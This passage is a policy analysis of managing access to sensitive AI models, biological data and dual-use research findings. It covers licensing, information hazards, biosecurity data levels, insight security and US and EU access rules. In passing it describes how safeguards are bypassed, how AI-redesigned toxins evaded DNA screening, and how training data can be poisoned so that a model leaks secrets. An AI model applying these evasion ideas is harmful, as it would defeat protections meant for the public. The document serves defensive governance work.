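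The university team might need only part of this. If it just asks the fine-tuned model questions, there is little to contain. If it lets the model run code or use other tools, the containment duties apply in full, and they matter more because fine-tuning may have made the model less restrained. The developer would hold most of these duties if the work takes place in its sandbox, and the university would if the team connects the model to tools on its own computers.

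### Where the work should happen

The 30-day limit works only if the model stays with the developer. Once the team has the weights, the developer can ask for a deletion certificate on day 30 but cannot confirm that every copy is gone. Any copy could also leak, as LLaMA's weights did.

A fine-tuning interface is enough for many projects and is usually the easiest arrangement for both sides. But some researchers need to run their own programs on the model's internals, or have data that the owner must not see. A secure enclave suits their projects, as long as the hardware stays in a building that the owner or a trusted host controls.

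On-site work is better than remote access when the project involves confidential documents or laboratory equipment, or when a theft would do so much damage that remote access is too risky. One case study in Carter and Butchello's report for NTI concerns a US national laboratory that holds tools for biodefence. The laboratory plans to share some of its design tools with vetted collaborators, but outsiders can use the systems that combine AI models with experiments only at its facilities, under direct supervision. On-site work is expensive for visitors, and a month away from home may be impossible for someone with teaching duties or small children.

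The owner can also run the model on the researchers' behalf. In another of the NTI case studies, a national laboratory has a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States. Federal agencies submit scenarios, and the laboratory runs them and explains the results in briefings. This keeps the model very secure, but running it takes so much computing power that few agencies can use it at once. This arrangement would suit a researcher with a few fixed questions much better than the university team, which will probably need to change its experiment many times.

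### Licences and onward sharing

An owner that sends out weights or data relies on a licence to control what recipients do with them. Carter and Butchello's proposed terms allow limited sharing at level 2 and none at levels 3 and 4. At level 1, an ordinary open-source licence may be enough. The MIT licence, for example, lets anyone use, change and distribute software as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text.

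Owners can also use a licence to require recipients to keep built-in safeguards, such as watermarks or programs that screen requests. The licence gives owners grounds to act if they learn of a violation, but they can rarely see what happens on a recipient's computers. Licences are therefore most useful with institutions that have a reputation and funding to lose.

A licence should also cover altered versions of the model. Suppose a hospital downloads the gene-therapy model that designs AAV variants and fine-tunes it on its patients' antibody data. If the licence mentions only the original weights, the hospital might reasonably think it can give its version to a second hospital. The owner should extend the ban on sharing to anything derived from the weights. The owner should also ask the hospital to report signs that its version works on other viruses, because that could raise the tool's rating.

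Writing such terms is expensive for small organisations. In one of the NTI case studies, a foundation that shares biological datasets found that a single licence often did not suit the data's creators, some of whom wanted time to publish or apply for patents first. Resolving this took significant time and legal fees. Another small organisation expected to need legal advice on export controls and different agreements for different parts of its work.

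There is no standard licence for biological AI tools, and several interviewees said templates would help. A template could set standard clauses on onward sharing, safeguards, reporting incidents and deletion, and leave the rest to a short schedule for each project. But an owner can only offer terms that its own sources allow, so if it trained the tool on data from several groups, it has to check each group's conditions before offering the tool to anyone else.

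### Shared platforms for biological tools

Carter and Butchello suggest shared platforms, which would spread the cost of servers, legal advice and user checks over many tools. The platforms would also help developers with cybersecurity, and help researchers compare similar tools and find up-to-date versions.

Carter and Butchello distinguish two kinds of platform. One serves an existing community, such as researchers with the same funder. Its operators already know the members and their projects, so they can judge whether somebody needs a high-risk tool. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own AI tools. The other kind is open to researchers from any community and is better suited to lower-risk tools, which have many users and many close alternatives.

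The NTI case studies support sharing the cost. The two national laboratories already had the computing power, lawyers and procedures they needed, while the smaller organisations struggled with fees and staff time. Both laboratories still faced the life sciences' strong expectation of openness, and the group with the epidemic model found few journals that would publish its results without open access to the model. A platform that gives reviewers supervised access to the code, data and weights might satisfy more journals.

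These are only six cases, and in three of them the organisation was still designing its arrangements. None provides evidence on whether managed access prevented misuse, so they are more useful for understanding what makes managed access difficult to run than for judging how much it improves safety.

A shared platform also puts many tools in one place. If 20 laboratories each had a 5% chance of having their tool stolen in a given year, an average of one tool a year would be stolen. If a platform held all 20 and had a 1% chance of a breach each year, the average would fall to 0.2 tools a year, but a single breach would expose all 20. The platform would be worse on average only if its chance of a breach exceeded 5%, which is possible because 20 tools are a more attractive target than one.

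The platform can limit the damage by storing high-risk tools separately, with different keys and administrators. It should match its security to the most dangerous tool it holds, which may make the platform too expensive for harmless tools. Level 1 tools can stay on ordinary public sites. For a small university laboratory with a level 3 or 4 tool, a well-run platform is probably the best option, as long as the laboratory can move the tool elsewhere if the platform closes or changes its terms.

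## Deciding which findings and data to share

Research on a sensitive model can produce results that people could use to cause harm even without access to the model. Examples include a dataset on a virus, a way to bypass a safeguard, and a list of tasks at which the model did alarmingly well. A collaboration agreement may require the researchers to report some of these results to the model's owner, but they still have to decide what to share with everyone else.

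The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. The danger may lie in details, such as the genome of a lethal virus, or in the general idea. Even when every fact is already public, drawing attention to the one that matters can cause harm. Deleting numbers from a paper helps only with dangerous details, since the title alone may give away the idea.

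A research group has roughly six options, which it can combine:

| Option | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The possible harm is small, or many defenders need the information | Nobody can take it back |
| Delay | A fix is on its way | Others may find or publish the same thing first |
| Redaction (publishing the conclusion without some details) | The danger lies in the details | Readers cannot check the work, and experts may fill the gaps |
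| Disclosure to affected parties | A few known organisations can fix the problem | Everyone else stays exposed and unaware |
| Controlled access | Other researchers need the full material | Somebody has to vet applicants for years |
| Silence | No defence exists and rediscovery is unlikely | No outsider can correct a mistake |

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues described setting a drug-design model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. They published this as a warning but withheld the new structures. The paper still gave the idea to readers who had not thought of it, a risk they accepted to alert other drug designers.

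Redaction works badly if scientists with a good reason to see the details cannot get them. In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended removing the methods from two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials had no practical system for passing the methods to the flu researchers who needed them. The board reversed its advice after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

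### When publication helps defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined the debate over GPT-2 and found that both sides had borrowed their ideas from computer security. For instance, one of the Brown University students who replicated the model criticised OpenAI's delay of several months because people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons from software would apply to AI.

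In their framework, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. It most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. What a group publishes changes who is in that zone. A scientific insight helps capable attackers, code helps less capable ones, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

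Defenders also have to be able to do something with the knowledge. A solution must exist, enough people must work on it, and it must reach those at risk at a reasonable cost. Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula, but a simple one captures much of their argument:

security value of publishing = (1 − k) × f × P − (1 − m) × u × H

Here k is the chance that defenders would get the finding anyway, and m is the chance that attackers would. The chance that defenders turn the finding into a fix that reaches people is f, and P is the harm the fix would prevent. The chance that attackers can use the finding is u, and H is the harm they would do.

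| Finding (invented figures) | k | f | m | u | Value, if P and H are both 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 72 − 25 = +47 |
| Way to make a virus more dangerous | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8 − 18 = −10 |
| The same, once a vaccine is likely | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 24 − 18 = +6 |

The main difference between software and biology is how easily vulnerabilities can be fixed. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, but some viruses, such as HIV, have resisted vaccination altogether. Physical systems can also be hard to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

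Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws because it often exploits social habits. For example, criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their framework covers only security, so a finding whose publication would harm security on balance might still be worth publishing for its benefits to medicine or science.

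The software side of the comparison has weakened since 2020 because AI models now find flaws faster than maintainers can repair them, as Project Glasswing showed. This makes f lower for a batch of thousands of flaws than for one, so publishing a flaw before its patch reaches users is more dangerous.

Researchers often defend publication on the grounds that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good rule for setting policy, since otherwise every group could excuse itself by pointing to the others. It is harder to follow when a rival's paper is due next week, because withholding your own then protects almost nobody.

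### Five levels for biological data

Data is a natural place to apply controls, because biological models depend heavily on it and laboratory measurements are expensive to repeat. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, Science, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), lists the data and possible controls for each level. Each level keeps the controls of the previous one and adds more.

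| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of concern (most biological data) | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed | Access logs, download limits |
| BDL-2 | Which hosts a virus can infect, how it survives outside them or how it escapes detection, for families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity | Physical security keys, watermarks |
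| BDL-3 | Spread, severity, immune evasion or drug resistance, for families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use | A trusted research environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | How variants exceed known natural strains in spread, severity or immune evasion, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, a full record of the data's origin |

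In a trusted research environment, researchers send their code to the data and take away only results that somebody has checked. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study English health records this way. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop researchers from exporting the weights of models they train on the most hazardous data.

There is some evidence that withholding training data limits a model's sensitive capabilities. The protein model ESM3 did worse on virus tasks when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. The genome model Evo 2 also did worse on such tasks when trained without viruses that infect complex organisms. But after researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity.

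Because many such sequences are already public, the proposal covers only newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that functional data, which links a virus's genes to what the virus does, matters more than sequences alone. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences and that the levels would need revision if this approach keeps improving.

The levels are also too coarse for some harmless work. AAV, the harmless virus used in gene therapy, belongs to the same family as parvovirus B19, which makes children ill, so under a literal reading of the levels, new measurements of how AAV escapes immunity could count as BDL-3. Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary and want an expert board to specify viral families, data types and quantities. An exemption for AAV would be a sensible early addition.

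That board would be independent of research funding agencies, and its rules would bind private laboratories as well as government grantees. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, get an answer by a guaranteed date, and could appeal to a neutral body. Existing systems often lack these protections. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and their refusals are hard or impossible to appeal.

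More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on dangerous biological data in general, but that endorsement does not cover these five levels specifically. Outbreaks are the hardest case, because scientists then need the most sensitive data immediately. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Because the first few days may matter most, the board should decide in advance who will declare an outbreak significant and by what criteria.

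### Microsoft's study of DNA screening

The best-developed example of controlled access to methods comes from Microsoft. In 2023, its researchers began testing whether AI could help a buyer get dangerous DNA past suppliers' screening software. They used open-source protein-design tools to rewrite 72 toxins and other proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants meant to have different sequences but the same function as the originals. Screening programs missed many of them.

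Wittmann and colleagues treated this as a software flaw. They told the makers of the screening programs and the US government in confidence, helped develop patches, and then published the study in Science in October 2025. The patched programs caught on average 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made these proteins in a laboratory, so the danger of the remaining 3% is unknown.

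The paper describes the method in general terms, and IBBIS, the Geneva non-profit that writes customer-screening forms, controls access to the rest of the material. IBBIS sorts this material into tiers by hazard, from summaries up to the working software. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved users sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the service indefinitely. The arrangement also allows material to be declassified, or passed to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes.

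The release suited this finding because a small number of companies could fix the problem with software, even though the hazard was biological. The same approach would help less with a problem that had no patch. Because the design tools are public and a skilled team could rebuild the method, withholding the software mainly stops people who could run it but not build it themselves. Researchers who want to replicate the study can at least apply for the material, which the flu scientists of 2011 could not do.

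### Test results and exchanges between developers

An evaluation produces questions, model answers and scores, and these carry different risks. An attacker can use the scores to choose a model, and may learn something directly from correct answers. Published questions tend to end up in training data, which spoils the test.

SecureBio kept most of its Virology Capabilities Test private but published the main results in April 2025. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% of the questions right, while expert virologists got 22.1% in their own specialities. Another benchmark, WMDP, removed sensitive material and published the remaining questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Anyone can run that test, but without the sensitive material, a high score is weaker evidence that a model could help with a weapon.

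Governments withhold more. In 2024, AISI said it would publish only selected results and keep its detailed methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. Its first published results identified five models by colour instead of name. By 2026 it was naming models and reporting how often they completed a simulated attack, which is far more useful to outsiders. Anthropic has relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for tests related to nuclear weapons, and the agency gives the company only high-level results.

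A reasonable compromise is for developers to publish the score, the number of questions, the human comparison and the test conditions, and to show the questions only to approved evaluators. Outsiders can then judge the test's design even if they cannot repeat the test. If a developer reports only that a model "did not cross the threshold", outsiders cannot check that claim.

Developers can also tell each other things that they do not tell the public. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

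- vulnerabilities, such as a technique that gets past safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Such an exchange is valuable because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. But it does not include the Chinese makers of the leading open-weight models, or the university laboratories that build biological tools. A researcher who finds a flaw affecting many models should not assume that telling one member will warn everyone who needs to know.

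### Why know-how is hard to contain

Developers also have to protect what their staff know about building models. In their July 2026 report for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include ways to train a model, improve it after training, and run it efficiently. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A competitor who stole two years' worth of these advances could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing.

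A thief can use stolen model weights immediately, but they are only one model. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has data, engineers and computing power. Limits on outgoing data do little to protect training methods, because a valuable idea may be short enough to say in one sentence.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from RAND's work on model weights. The six new ones are surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, coaxing information out of staff, former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. Their 20 experts worried most about attacks that involve people. They thought even amateurs could use several routes, including former employees and exposed passwords. Internal AI assistants are a newer concern, because one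 with access to all of a company's code may reveal a secret project to an employee who isn't working on it.

The report's five insight security levels (ISLs) match the attackers on RAND's scale for weights and add to the protections there.

| Level | Examples of measures it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI tools for internal tests; intrusion detection |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
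| ISL3 | Formal compartments with access lists; software that detects data leaving; no personal devices |
| ISL4 | Networks with no outside connection; no externally hosted coding assistants; review of staff publications |
| ISL5 | No remote work; nobody works in two of the top compartments; living quarters on site |

The central principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The experts agreed on this principle and on the lower levels. They mostly agreed that the upper levels would be effective but disruptive, but disagreed about whether protecting any particular secret was worth the disruption.

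The answer depends partly on how long the secret would last anyway. If n people know it, each leaks at a yearly rate λ, and outsiders discover it independently at a yearly rate μ, then:

chance it is still secret after t years = e^(−(n × λ + μ) × t)

If 50 people know about a finding, each has a 1% chance of leaking it within a year, and outsiders would take two years on average to discover it themselves, the chance that it is still secret after one year is 37%. Limiting it to 10 people raises that chance to 55%, but even if nobody leaked it, the chance would be only 61% because outsiders might still discover it. Restricting access to a small group therefore makes the most sense for ideas that few outsiders are close to finding.

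### The Google engineer

The prosecution of Linwei Ding shows how an employee could take technical knowledge out of a well-funded company. Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The 2024 indictment alleged that he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and saved it as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

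Meanwhile, he founded a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, while he was there promoting it, an intern used his identity card to make it seem that he was in the office. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that he also told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products. The claim may have been a sales pitch, but it shows that he was offering his own knowledge as well as the files.

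In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months.

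The US State Department sanctioned Ding's business network in October, while he was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) counts five sanctioned entities in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Ding was sentenced more than four years after the first upload, and a court cannot erase what a person has learned. Several ISL3 measures address what Ding did, including software that detects data leaving the organisation and monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff. The law also protects trade secrets because they are commercially valuable, so it might not cover a university's dangerous but unprofitable finding. The university should therefore not count on prosecution as a deterrent.

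### A procedure for a research group

A small group can adapt the better features of these arrangements without building a government board. The time limits below are suggestions.

| When | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project starts | List results that could be dangerous, and give any new data a provisional level | Lead researcher and one reviewer |
| Within two days of an alarming result | Stop sharing it more widely and call the reviewers | Anyone on the team |
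| Before any paper, talk or code release | Choose among the six options | A subject expert, a security specialist and an outsider with no stake in the result |
| Within 30 days of a restriction | Hear any appeal | Somebody who took no part in the decision |
| Every six months, or when the facts change | Lift, narrow or renew the restriction | The reviewers, with written reasons |

The first step matters most, because a team that has spent two years on a dataset will find reasons to publish it. In 2021, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and universities, similarly recommended that research leaders review possible harms earlier in a project.

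Reviewers should record who knows about the finding, which harm they fear, which option they chose and why, and what would change their minds. They should keep commercial reasons separate from safety reasons. The record should describe the hazard but leave out any dangerous details, which belong in a separate encrypted file.

Reviewers should also ask who else has the same finding. If ten groups hold a dangerous result and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 40%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem "the unilateralist's curse". A group that wants to publish should therefore first ask the others why they have not.

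A restriction should end when a fix has reached most users, when equivalent information is public, or when the danger turns out to be smaller than the reviewers thought. In 2013, for example, researchers in California reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known to work against it. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The caution was reasonable at first, but giving a few specialist laboratories controlled access earlier might have settled the question sooner.

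The written policies of AI groups differ mostly in their defaults. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, adopted a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default", under which most results stay internal unless it explicitly decides to release them. Conjecture, a London company, published a policy in 2022 that sorts information into secret, private and public. Both groups mainly wanted to avoid speeding up AI in general, a much broader aim than restricting access to a virus dataset. A default of secrecy can suit a group whose every result may be hazardous, but in most laboratories it would keep harmless work from being shared. The procedure above instead makes sharing the default and requires reasons for each restriction.

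### What secrecy costs

Other scientists cannot replicate a study if the information they need is withheld. Controlled access partly solves this problem, but each applicant has to spend time on forms, and critics of the original study may fear being refused. An outside committee such as IBBIS's is better placed to grant critics access than the original researchers are.

Academics also have career reasons to share their work openly. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by an academic who serves on promotion committees, argues that these committees have only recently begun to value open-source software and would rarely give the same credit for a restricted release. Funders could help by counting approved users and completed replications as research output. Controls can also widen access if they come with better infrastructure. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026), Judd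 proposes managed access partly because American biological data is scattered across systems that do not work together.

Secrecy can slow safety work too. Suppose 20 groups know about a new way past safeguards, and each independently has a 10% chance of finding a remedy in a given month. The chance that at least one succeeds that month is 88%, compared with 27% if only three groups know. This is a reason to tell all 20 in confidence, which preserves most of the benefit of publication, although each additional group also makes a leak more likely.

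Companies can use safety as an excuse for keeping commercial secrets. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety. Readers could not tell how much each reason had influenced the decision. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that former staff believed it had become harder to publish results that might embarrass the company. Secrecy for profit is legal and sometimes reasonable, but it should not count as a safety measure. A company could show good faith by letting an outside reviewer see its reasons for withholding safety findings.

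When only a few insiders can see restricted findings, everyone else has to trust their account. Shevlane and Dafoe note that openness lets the public see what laboratories are working on and hold them accountable. Insiders also tend to share the same assumptions, so a mistaken belief about a hazard can go unchallenged for years. Rotating the reviewers and publishing a yearly count of restrictions, appeals and releases would show outsiders whether restricted findings are ever released, while revealing little to an attacker.

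## Meeting government rules on access

As of December 2026, the United States has no general requirement for a licence to publish an AI model or offer it to customers. But the government can restrict individual models within hours, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test and secure them, and California requires large developers to publish how they do so. Most university laboratories with a biological tool fall outside these frontier rules, but export law still applies to them.

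| 2026 | What the US government did | Legal basis | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Offered to review models for up to 30 days | Executive order to federal agencies | No |
| 12 June | Barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence | Export-control letter to Anthropic | Yes |
| By 25 June | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol | A request, with no published order | No |
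| 26 June | Let selected organisations use Mythos 5 | Authorisation under the 12 June controls | Yes |
| 30 June | Lifted the controls on both Claude models | Commerce Department decision | Restriction ended |
| 19 November | Removed an unenforced control on model weights; restricted remote use of advanced chips | Interim final rule under export law | Yes, for chips and servers |

### The June order

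American developers were already giving the government early access to their models. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reported in May that five leading developers had voluntary testing agreements with CAISI, which had completed more than 40 assessments. CAISI had no permanent legal standing.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, told several agencies to build a second route by early August:

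1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark.
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners who get early access.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public may wait considerably longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

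The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or approval. It also concerns only cyber abilities, so a biological tool at NTI's level 4 would not become a covered model.

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form. Another firm, HSF Kramer, thinks the threat of sudden export controls makes opting out risky. That is plausible, but taking part did not protect Anthropic. The government imposed the controls even though the company had previewed its new model for officials and worked with them on the risks.

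### The ban on foreign nationals

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that officials cited ways to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate US citizens from other users, so it turned both models off for everyone.

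The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. The legal publication Lawfare explains that these letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation normally requires. Just Security notes that Commerce has used them fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, this letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

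Lawyers disagree about whether the act reaches this far. US rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" requires a "release" of the technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that a model's answers are released to the user, but the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled technology in their answers. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also said that potential access is not a release. Lawfare considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but the objection seems strong for hosted access, since a customer never receives the weights. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so it did not test the objection in court.

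On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may work better than litigation. The controls ended after 18 days, but nobody knows how quickly a court would have acted.

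Critics also questioned the factual basis. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes the security expert Alex Stamos, who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models. Stamos works for an AI security company. The government published no evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had any that he did not see.

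### Becoming a trusted partner

OpenAI's restriction had a different legal footing because the company could formally have refused the government's request, although it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, Combs (2026) quotes the company as saying that, at the government's request, it was limiting its new models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". O'Brien describes the roughly 20 customers as approved by the administration. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default.

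In July, CNBC's sources said the administration was now dictating which companies got access to the latest models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a repost of the CNBC report). Both accounts could be true if officials shape the list of customers without formally approving the release. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) treats the change as a transfer of power from developers to the government.

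The order gives two purposes for choosing partners, promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure, but sets no criteria. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies competing to join a programme that outsiders do not understand. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director would not name the developers in the testing programme in August.

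*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read the government's review framework by September, but the government had not published it and had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Secrecy makes sense for the NSA's test questions, but not for the criteria for partners or the application process.

An organisation that wants early access can therefore only prepare a case for it. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that agencies should help to get security tools. An applicant of this kind should therefore say which essential service it protects and how it would secure the account. It should also plan for refusal, since the order creates no right to access that an applicant could enforce in court.

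### Export rules on weights and chips

The United States briefly had a written control on model weights. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule covering certain advanced closed-weight models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10^26 calculations in training. Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence, and BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. The rule did not cover published weights.

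On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025)). The entry for model weights stayed on the control list until its formal removal on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

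An owner that sends weights abroad no longer has to check them against that entry. It still has to check sanctions lists and must not knowingly support a foreign weapons programme. It could also receive a letter like Anthropic's.

The new rule controls hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies in restricted countries from renting computing power that they could not buy. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know the centre will provide companies based in China or another restricted country with more than the computing power of about 760 Nvidia H100 processors.

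The rule can still affect people who share models. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule extends beyond the data centre's direct customer to anyone for whom that customer trains or provides models. A British company that rents a large cluster and uses it to serve a Chinese client may therefore face questions about the client. Data centres that already provide "significant" computing to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

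WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to impose all of these restrictions. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers, but Congress has not passed it. A host should comply in the meantime but not assume the rule will survive unchanged.

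### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

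The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that does not sign it still has to meet the act's requirements by other means. The Code goes into more detail on two points:

- **Security.** Signatories name the attackers they intend to stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state and insiders. This comes closest to RAND's SL3. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.
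- **Outside evaluation.** Signatories bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. The proposed levels AL1 to AL3 are one reading of how much access they should get.

The exemption for weaker models follows the logic of marginal risk, but a developer should compare the particular dangerous abilities before relying on it.

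The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent information requests that month. It can request information without accusing a developer of wrongdoing, but it must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline. A false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine. The Commission can also evaluate a model through an API or by other means, and restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer should therefore keep dated versions of its test results, evaluators' terms and security decisions, instead of reconstructing them after a request arrives.

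None of these duties specifies which nationalities a developer may serve. The duties also do not cover most specialised biological tools, which use far less computing power and often are not general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues' proposal for ESM3 would close part of this gap, but it is not the Commission's position.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights and use outside assessors. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

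The act counts the theft of weights as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. Signatories of the EU's Code report any serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. A developer subject to both should use the European rule to decide when to raise an internal alarm, because the harm from stolen weights may appear months later or never come to light.

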